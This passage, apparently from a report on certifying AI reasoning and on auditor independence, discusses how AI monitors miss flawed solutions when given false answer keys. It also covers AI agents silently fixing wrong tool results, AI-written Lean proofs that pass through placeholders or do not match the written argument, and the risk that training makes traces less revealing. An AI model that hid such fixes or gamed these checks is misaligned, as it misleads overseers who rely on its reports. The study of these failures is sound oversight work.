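Agreement can be much worse when reviewers judge an agent's conduct. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. Two annotators judged from 40 traces whether the agent had verified its work. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the difficulty is that agents often replaced a wrong result with the right one without comment. In one trace, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent carried on with 6. Anyone certifying that an agent "checks its work" needs a definition of checking that covers such cases.

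### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (15.6%) had faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the errors in those 24 by how much the answer depended on them.

| Where the error occurred | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an exploratory attempt, or in a claim the model later corrected | 8 |
| In a side remark that the answer did not need | 7 |
| In a number or some algebra, without changing the answer | 7 |
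| In the argument that the answer rested on | 2 |

One of the last two was about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model answered "down", but its reasoning was that the amplitude, a different quantity, goes down. The answer was right only because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency.

The certifier's definition of a material flaw could therefore decide the outcome. If every false statement counts, the flaw rate among the right answers is 15.6%, and the solutions fail at a tolerable rate of 5%. If only errors the answer depends on count, the rate is 1.3%, with an upper 95% limit of about 4%, and the solutions pass. This analysis treats the solutions as independent, although up to three of them answer the same question. The narrow definition suits a user who wants to know whether the argument supports the answer. Someone who plans to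 reuse the intermediate results needs the broad definition, because an error that was harmless in one calculation could spoil another.

Even under the broad definition, annotators did not count a missing step as an error unless it led to a false statement, and missing steps are what non-expert readers notice least. The researchers also had the right answers when they settled the labels, which may have made them less likely to spot subtle errors in solutions that reached those answers. The true number of flawed solutions could therefore be higher than 24. The study covers only mistakes that appear in the text, so it does not estimate how often a trace fails to show the model's real reasons.

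### What a supplied answer does to AI reviewers

Yeadon and colleagues also tested how well eight AI monitors, rather than human reviewers, find these errors. Each monitor read the solutions first without the correct answer and then with it. When the monitors had the correct answer, their sensitivity rose by 30 percentage points on solutions that reached a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, it fell from about 52% to 44%, though this drop could be due to chance. The instructions had warned the monitors that a right answer does not make the reasoning sound.

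Much of the improvement could have come from comparing answers with the answer key. A simple program that flags a solution whenever its answer differs from the key would catch all 83 wrong answers and raise no false alarms, but it would miss all 24 cases of faulty reasoning behind a right answer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and the share of sound solutions it passes, would still be 89%, compared with 80% for the monitors when they had the key.

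The researchers then gave seven of the monitors 82 solutions with wrong answers, along with an answer key that listed each wrong answer as correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer at all. In 177 cases, a monitor working without an answer had identified the exact step where the solution first went wrong. With the false key, the monitors passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

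False reference answers also misled stronger monitors. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate of them, flagged 83% of the wrong solutions when it had no reference answer and 19% when it had the false one. It is reasonable to trust a reliable answer key, but many keys contain mistakes. Of the 99 exam questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

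The experiment doesn't show how far a false key would sway a physicist, so the 66-point drop can't be applied to human reviewers. The drop matters to a human certifier mainly when AI screens the traces first. Suppose 100 traces end in a wrong answer that also appears in the developer's key, and a monitor like Fable 5 decides which traces the certifier reads. She will see 83 of them if the monitor doesn't have the key, but only 19 if it does. In the second case, she can't find the flaws in the other 81 unless she also samples traces that the monitor cleared.

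The certifier could have the developer run the monitor without the key, save its verdicts, and then run it again with the key. Experts would then read every trace flagged in either run, but they should be cautious about the monitor's explanations. When the researchers paired 50 sound solutions with a wrong answer, flagging rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags cited a particular step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion. The monitor can therefore flag a specific step in sound reasoning because the answer doesn't match the key.

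### Eighteen reports on ten mathematical results

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented AI-generated solutions to, or major progress on, ten long-standing problems. An internal model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated each argument into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. So outside reviewers had finished manuscripts to read, which may leave out mistakes and false starts in the model's original reasoning.

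*Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) brings together 18 reports on individual chapters of OpenAI's manuscript, covering all ten chapters. After these reports, no confirmed substantive error remains in any main result. Sienicki and Sienicki organised and contributed to the review project they assess, and they acknowledge that they are not independent of it.

The reviewers accepted more than they checked. Sienicki and Sienicki report that some difficult parts of the proofs have been only partly reconstructed, and name the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture as the clearest priority for more work. In their own early note on the quantum games chapter, they examined one lemma and left the rest of the proof to specialists. They also caution that 18 documents should not be counted as 18 independent reviewers. Someone who knew only that every chapter had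 a favourable report could easily assume that experts had checked every proof in full.

Later research supports some of the results. Other mathematicians have reused the method from the chapter on non-sofic groups, which is some evidence that it works. A stronger theorem now exists for the closest vector problem, but it implies OpenAI's result only if their assumptions match. An entry in a reference work shows that people know about a result, but it doesn't show that anyone has verified it.

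The reports are also weak evidence of how often the model makes mistakes. Even if the reviewers had checked all ten results perfectly, finding no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. And OpenAI chose which ten to publish.

### The missing overbar

Sienicki and Sienicki at first reported an error in the chapter on quantum games but later withdrew the report. The lemma concerns players who play many rounds of a game. Its proof repeatedly selects a round that the players have a substantial chance of losing, and continues as long as the average chance of losing a remaining round is above a threshold. In the formula that the Sienickis examined, the condition for continuing instead used the average chance of winning.

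They correctly showed that this version fails. Suppose there are two rounds, the players have a 95% chance of winning each, and the threshold is 10%. The average chance of winning is above the threshold, so the procedure continues. But it then needs a round with more than a 10% chance of losing, and the chance of losing each round is only 5%.

OpenAI's manuscript had the right formula. The formula used an overbar, a line above a symbol, to turn "win" into "lose", and software dropped the overbar when extracting the text. The Sienickis suggested that a symbol had gone missing, and their proposed repair matched the condition already in the manuscript. But they blamed the manuscript for the error and took the case as a lesson in how AI-written proofs can hide a reversal.

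A certifier should compare every reported flaw with the original trace before counting it. Adding a second reader doesn't help if both readers use the same converted text, since both will see the same false error. The Sienickis' note gave the page number and a checksum, a code that identifies the exact file, so others could find the formula and compare.

A first verdict can also be too favourable. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) described the company's attempts at ten research problems whose authors already knew the solutions. OpenAI initially thought its proof for the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

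### Stating what the reviewer checked

Sienicki and Sienicki propose that each report start with a standard header listing the exact manuscript version, the date, the reviewer's expertise, the extent of the checking, any AI or formal tools used, and the parts that remain unresolved. They also want withdrawn objections to stay on the record, with the reason for withdrawal.

Such a scope statement would make a sampled certificate much easier to interpret. Suppose an expert reads 299 traces and finds nothing wrong, but reworks every calculation in only 59 of them, chosen at random. If she would have noticed any sign of misconduct while reading, she can rule out a misconduct rate of 1%. For errors that only show up when someone redoes the calculation, she can rule out only a rate of 5%. A certificate that mentions only the 299 traces would overstate what she knows about the calculations.

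The statement should also list any outside results she accepted without checking. If 50 of the derivations rely on the same published formula, one mistake in that formula could make all 50 wrong. Naming the formula lets a specialist check it once for everyone.

### What machine checking leaves for the expert

Sampling can put an upper bound on the rate of flaws, but a single wrong step can invalidate a proof. Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that the AI-generated draft behind the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 250,000 pages. If one page of a draft that long had a fatal error, an expert who read 299 pages at random would have about a 0.12% chance of reading that page.

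Lean can check every step of a proof instead of a sample. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and the program checks that each inference follows the rules of logic. Writing such proofs used to take people years, but AI has made it much faster. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work, while Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

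Experts don't need to sample the steps of a complete proof that Lean has accepted, but they do need to know that it is complete. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 AI-written proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. Software can search for these placeholders. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) report that OpenAI's ten proofs contain none.

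It is harder to confirm that Lean has checked the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows all three numbers to be zero. Lean would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous because Lean can accept its proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a theorem about gases that was true only because the class of functions it described contained nothing but the zero function. Lean accepted the proof, but a human reviewer found the problem.

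In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more mathematical papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a certifier who treated every paper with Lean code as verified would be wrong about roughly one in eight.

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much an expert still has to read to check the ten August results. The Lean proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, so an expert can skip more than 99% of the material. But the statements rely on 218 definitions that were written for these proofs rather than taken from Lean's shared library, and a specialist has to compare each one with its usual meaning. OpenAI's records label the project "agent-reviewed", which suggests that no human expert had made these comparisons, although someone may have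 read the statements without recording it.

One of the ten results disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when an algebraic structure determines the group it came from. A critic objected that the groups in the proof lack a property the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi present the dispute as unresolved after four weeks, but they also report that the Lean statement includes the property, with its standard definition. If so, the accepted proof resolves the objection, and experts can concentrate on checking the statement's other definitions.

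Some projects now make this reading a separate task. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), an author of the original mathematical paper helped check the main Lean statement and every definition it depends on. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) kept the statements in separate files so reviewers could assess them without following the proof. A certifier could ask for separate files too and have experts read every statement instead of a sample.

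AI can also help check whether a Lean statement matches the claim in the paper. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to do this. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can settle the question, because a formal comparison would first need a formal version of the paper's claim, and someone would have to check that version too. Their argument rules out a formal proof that the two match, but a language model might still judge the match as well as a person does. Researchers could test both on planted mismatches.

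Even a correct Lean proof of the right theorem doesn't show that the written argument is sound, because an AI translating a faulty proof may repair it or prove the theorem another way without saying so. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem can still be right, just as a physics solution can reach the right answer through a bad step.

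DeMillo and Lipton (2026) make a broader objection in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that mathematicians come to trust and use a theorem by reading, criticising and simplifying its proof, and that a flood of unread proofs uses up the attention they need for this. The objection matters most to people who want to learn from an argument. An engineer who only needs the theorem to be true can rely on Lean to check the proof and an expert to check the statement. But if a certificate covers the written reasoning, an expert still has to read that reasoning.

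## Who appoints and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

An expert who finds a flaw in an AI's reasoning has to report it, but the developer her report would hurt may be paying her. Company auditors are in the same position. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein point out in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that companies hire, pay and sometimes fire the auditors who are meant to protect shareholders. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and one known for leniency may attract other clients.

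### Bias in honest auditors

An auditor can favour a client without being corrupt. According to a summary by Martin, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that people can't control their biases even when they try, and that a little ambiguity is enough to bias their judgment. They therefore doubted that stricter accounting standards would help much. They also doubted the value of disclosing conflicts of interest, because investors can't tell how far to discount the auditor's opinion, and disclosure may make the auditor more biased.

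Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this kind of bias in experiments. Participants' judgments shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said.

Such bias can easily affect reviews of reasoning traces, because reviewers must often make close calls about whether an error is material or whether an agent had a good reason to remove a test. A reviewer who gives the developer the benefit of the doubt in every close case may sincerely certify traces that a reviewer with no ties to the developer would reject. The threat of a fine for dishonesty would not change her verdict, because she doesn't think she is being dishonest.

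### The experiment

The misreporting was more blatant in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a scheme the state's High Court introduced in 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire auditors to measure their emissions in three seasons each year. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could ban those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. So auditors were presumably reporting some readings they had never taken.

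*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement in a sample of 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new arrangement, and the other 240 kept hiring and paying their own auditors. The new arrangement had four parts.

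1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

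Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The researchers didn't tell those auditors about the rechecks or use the results to set their pay.

### Truthful reports and cleaner plants

Auditors working for the plants reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. The auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, but 59% were over it when rechecked.

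The next table covers all the pollutants and is calculated from the paper's estimates.

| | Plant hired the auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| False reports of compliance | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The new arrangement therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported false violations, those hired by the plants reported about 35% of actual violations, and those under the new arrangement reported about 86%. Auditors' sensitivity, in the sense used for trace reviewers, more than doubled, though probably because they became more willing to measure and report pollution rather than better at it. A larger sample would not have had the same effect, because an auditor who has decided to pass a plant can pass 300 readings as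 easily as 30.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two and found that firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. An honest record with other clients is therefore weak evidence that a certifier will be honest about a developer that pays her.

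Some false reporting continued. Under the new arrangement, 39% of the particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For a common measure of organic pollution in water, one standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit. Much of the reduction comes from a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had other evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

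Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because truthful reports put the worst polluters at much greater risk of severe punishment than the others. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

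### Why the four parts belong together

Every plant under the new arrangement got all the changes at once, because there were too few plants to test each change separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much each one contributed, though there is some weaker evidence. Reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, while reports from the comparison plants stayed flat. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing suggests that the bonus mattered. Auditors also reported more accurately at the comparison plants after a recent recheck of one of their clients, perhaps because they realised these plants could be rechecked too.

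The case for using all four parts rests partly on economic reasoning. With higher pay alone, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. If rechecks had been the only change, plants could still have chosen lenient auditors, who would have had a reason to protect their reputation for leniency. Random assignment removes the reward for leniency, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling may still skip the work.

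The rechecks would need changes to work for reasoning traces. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, the colleges had an 89% chance of rechecking at least one, and a false reading was easy to expose. If a second expert rechecks 20% of a reviewer's 299 traces, or about 60, and 1% of traces are flawed, there is only a 45% chance that those 60 contain a flaw. A reviewer who passed every trace unread would therefore escape detection more often than not, even if the second expert missed nothing.

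Planted errors would expose the reviewer more reliably. They would also be a better basis for bonuses than agreement with a second expert, which could reward her for guessing the other expert's answer. The bonus should count false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise she could earn it by flagging every trace.

Paying for accuracy may also improve trace reviews less than it improved the Gujarat audits. Inventing a pollution reading is deliberate, so a bonus for accuracy can deter it. But Moore and colleagues found that incentives did not remove the bias that comes from being on someone's side. Random assignment and outside payment may therefore matter more when the reviewer must use judgment.

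### What outside appointment may cost

A developer could object that an outside body will appoint auditors who don't understand the developer's systems. The Gujarat experiment is weak evidence against this objection because its auditors measured a standard list of pollutants with standard equipment, so one certified firm could replace another. Enough firms volunteered to fill all the places. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, and suggest appointing them for longer than a year.

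Far fewer people can audit a leading AI company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the most advanced AI. Many experts own shares in the leading AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so auditors' methods may also fall behind.

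An auditor appointed by an outside body could also be denied access to the developer's models. Developers currently submit to evaluation voluntarily, and an evaluator who upsets one may not see its next model. But that is also a reason to distrust an evaluator chosen by the developer. A law or contract that guaranteed access would help the auditor, whoever appointed her.

These drawbacks are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured them for AI audits. An appointing body could reduce them by choosing at random from a short list of qualified experts and keeping the same one for several years. Brundage and colleagues suggest that former employees of AI companies could work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company.

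### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers a company's safety and security as a whole, of which reasoning traces are a small part. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
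| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model and its reasoning traces, with written statements about training | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs, internal safety documents, interviews with staff | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
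| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They did not consider the top two levels feasible yet.

The difference between the first two levels matters for certifying traces. At AAL-1, the auditor relies on the company's word about how it trained the model. The companies whose graders accidentally saw reasoning traces didn't know it at the time, so even an honest statement would have been wrong. At AAL-2, the auditor could check a sample of training logs. Anthropic's largest error exposed about 8% of traces, so a random sample of 59 attempts would have had a 99% chance of including at least one exposed trace. For the 1.5% of attempts affected at OpenAI,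 the chance would have been 59%. The auditor would detect the exposure only if the logs recorded what the grader saw.

Under the proposal, auditors should also choose their own methods and draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason. The company should not train on an auditor's test material without her consent, which would reduce the risk that a model learns to satisfy the auditor.

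The proposal is more cautious about payment. It says fees should never depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues accept that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work. They list alternatives, such as payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, but don't choose among them, though they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. The money must come from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above. At the two levels they recommend for now, a developer could still choose and pay its auditor.

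AAL-2 requires auditors to avoid depending too heavily on one client. In other industries, the threshold for concern is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client. An auditor with six AI developers as equal clients and no other income would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest AI may need a higher threshold, which would weaken the protection.

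### What developers have agreed to so far

In the proposal, an earlier review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts as one of the first audits at AAL-1. At Anthropic's request, METR examined the company's own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

The largest step since January is a White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The government is considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

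The accord asks developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound, because an auditor who had helped design the controls could apparently review them without breaking the accord.

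Desai also reports that the AICPA and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, have announced a joint service. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. The quarterly tests should help keep certificates current, but the service doesn't change who pays for them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposed a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. It described AI safety claims as still resting entirely on evaluations by developers or by vendors they select. That is an overstatement, since government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models at public expense, though their access depends largely on developers' cooperation.

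A voluntary scheme also lets a developer avoid an audit it expects to fail. Around three in ten plants in Gujarat filed no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it. The researchers saw signs that especially dirty plants were among those that did not file.

### What a penalty can change

In Gujarat, the people who faced the penalties could cut the pollution themselves. An AI model that is refused a certificate will behave as before until its developer changes it or restricts what it can do. A penalty works only if it gives the developer enough reason to do so.

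Suppose failing certification would cost a developer $3 million in delays, and fixing the problem beforehand would cost $2 million. If an independent reviewer has a 90% chance of reporting the problem, leaving it alone has an expected cost of $2.7 million, so fixing it is cheaper. If a friendlier reviewer has a 50% chance, the expected cost falls to $1.5 million, and leaving it alone is cheaper. Independent review and penalties therefore depend on each other. The size of the penalty matters too. If only a disastrous result delays a release, a developer slightly above the tolerable flaw rate has little reason to act.

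The developer might also find an easier way to pass, such as training that makes the traces less revealing. Plants in Gujarat had a similar option, because they knew their audit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls just for the visit. Duflo and colleagues confirmed that pollution had fallen by measuring it again in a separate survey. After a developer reports a repair, a certifier should likewise check the agents' finished work as well as their traces.

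## Signatures without review, and laws that demand real review

Some of the auditors in Gujarat apparently made up their readings. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that checking can provide little real assurance even when nobody lies. By then, auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities.

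Power argues that it is hard to tell whether an audit works. If an organisation passes and nothing goes wrong, the auditor may have been careful, or the organisation may have been sound anyway. Auditors therefore defend their work by showing that they followed accepted procedures. They often check an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and the organisation learns to produce the records they want to see. After a scandal, people blame the particular auditor and call for more auditing. Power concludes that much of this checking reassures people without informing them.

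Ritual assurance is a check that reassures people but gives the same result whether or not the work is sound. A reviewer who flags 2% of flawed reasoning traces and 2% of sound ones provides ritual assurance, however long she spends reading.

A serious criticism of Power's argument is that he explains how audits can become hollow without measuring how many are. Almost any check gives comfort, including a good one, so comfort can't show whether an audit is hollow. In Gujarat, the same audit firms filled in the same kind of report far more honestly when the companies they audited no longer appointed and paid them. How a check is organised can therefore matter more than whether it follows a procedure.

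### Ten thousand documents a month

In many American states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. It can win without a trial by filing a sworn statement, called an affidavit, about the unpaid loan. At GMAC Mortgage, part of Ally Financial, an employee named Jeffrey Stephan led a team that signed these affidavits. He testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which would leave about a minute of working time for each if he did nothing else.

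According to each affidavit, Stephan had personal knowledge of the facts and had sworn to them before a notary. In June 2010, Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer who volunteered to help homeowners in Maine, questioned him under oath. Stephan agreed that when he signed, he knew only the figures, the borrower's name and whether he had authority to sign. He didn't check that the loan documents were attached, and he didn't sign in front of the notary.

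GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states that September. It called the problem procedural and said the facts in the affidavits were accurate. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America soon halted foreclosures too. In Cox's case, *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury*, the trial judge found that the affidavit had been filed in bad faith, cancelled the judgment against the homeowner and awarded her legal costs. Maine's highest court upheld the decision in 2011, calling the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice", but it didn't hold the lender in contempt. A Florida court had already penalised GMAC over a similar affidavit in 2006, but the practice continued.

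Federal regulators reviewed about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 mortgage companies and reported in 2011 that signers at other companies had also sworn to facts they hadn't checked. In 2012, the five largest companies, including Ally, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion that also covered other abuses.

The regulators found that most of the borrowers in those files were far behind on their payments, so GMAC may have been right about most of its facts. But Stephan would have signed a wrong affidavit just as readily, so his signature didn't help a judge tell whether the facts were right. A scope statement, like the one proposed for reviews of AI-written proofs, would have exposed this, because he could truthfully have sworn only that he had looked at the figures and the name, and no court should have accepted that.

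### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed even faster. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described the process in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a ProPublica investigation with The Capitol Forum. Software called PxDx flagged claims for tests or procedures that weren't on Cigna's list of acceptable ones for the diagnosis. A company doctor then signed off on the denials, usually in batches.

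According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor handled about 121,000 denials. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time, without opening the patients' files.

The signature implied that a doctor had judged the patient's case. Many states require such a judgment before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a letter signed by a Cigna medical director saying that a blood test was not medically necessary. He contested the denial, and an outside reviewer eventually overturned it. Few patients contested their denials, and Cigna had expected only about 5% to appeal.

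Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and that nobody is refused care, because the review happens after treatment. A congressional committee asked Cigna to explain, and patients sued in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of their case to proceed.

Software that compares codes may apply a rule more consistently than a tired doctor. Cigna could have defended the software by testing a random sample of its denials and publishing the error rate. Instead, the signatures implied that doctors had made 300,000 separate medical judgments.

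### Colorado's presumption

Legislators face the same problem with AI, because a company can have an employee approve whatever its software recommends. In November 2026, Colorado adopted rules for software that influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. The underlying law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. If software produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the company reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The company can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided independently analyzed substantial other information, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the company has gone against the software's output also counts.

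In the rules' example, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but she can probably rebut it if she can document her review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

An August draft applied the presumption only when the software's output matched the final outcome, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). Dropping that condition makes sense because the output can anchor a decision without matching it. For example, a manager who would have rated a candidate at 50 may settle on 70 after seeing a score of 90.

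Because the presumption determines whether the law's main duties apply, not whether the decision was fair, companies have a reason to document human review even if the review is poor. The presumption doesn't matter for tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review, because the Colorado General Assembly excluded them, although a bad summary can hide the fact that the reviewer needed.

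If the law does apply, a rejected person can ask for a human review. The company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish within 45, and AI may not assist. Under the more detailed August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the reviewer should not, where feasible, be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. The company must protect the reviewer from retaliation and keep timestamps, a list of the evidence available to her, and her written justification.

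One example in that draft is less demanding. A shop's software rejects a customer who applies for a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and no further review is needed. She could confirm both without noticing that the threshold was unreasonable.

The consequences are also uncertain. Staney reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law, that companies get 60 days to correct a violation, and that a court has suspended enforcement while xAI challenges the law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that officials have promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them. The Chamber wants more certainty for businesses, but the vagueness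 also matters to rejected applicants, because a reviewer who sincerely approves everything may not be committing an egregious or intentional violation.

### Corroboration in California

California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must first corroborate its output with other information. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on September 30, 2026, and that it takes effect on July 1, 2027.

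A June analysis by the California Legislature lists evidence the reviewer can use to check the system's conclusion, including managers' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's output, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the conclusion, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer is not allowed to use it.

An earlier, stricter version of the bill, which the California Legislature was considering in April, required an "independent investigation" whenever a system's output assisted in such a decision. A reviewer told to corroborate a conclusion is more likely to look for support than for mistakes. The senior auditors who saw a company's own profit figure first had the same problem.

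The supporting documents may also contain the same error. Suppose a faulty scanner makes a warehouse worker look idle. The software issues a warning, a manager repeats the idle time in an evaluation, and both go into the personnel file. A reviewer could find that the evaluation supports the warning and never learn that the scanner was faulty. She would be more likely to find out if she interviewed the worker.

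The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, and workers can't sue. Amazon told The Verge that it had dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse in about a year. It denied that software made those decisions and said supervisors could override the system. If a California employer dismissed that many people without corroboration, the maximum penalty would be $150,000 at one violation each, which a large employer might find cheaper than careful review.

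Separate California privacy rules take effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only if software makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Cigna's doctors would probably have met the requirements for knowledge and authority but failed the one for analysis. As in Colorado, a company that can show human involvement avoids duties that would otherwise apply.

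### European rules and rulings

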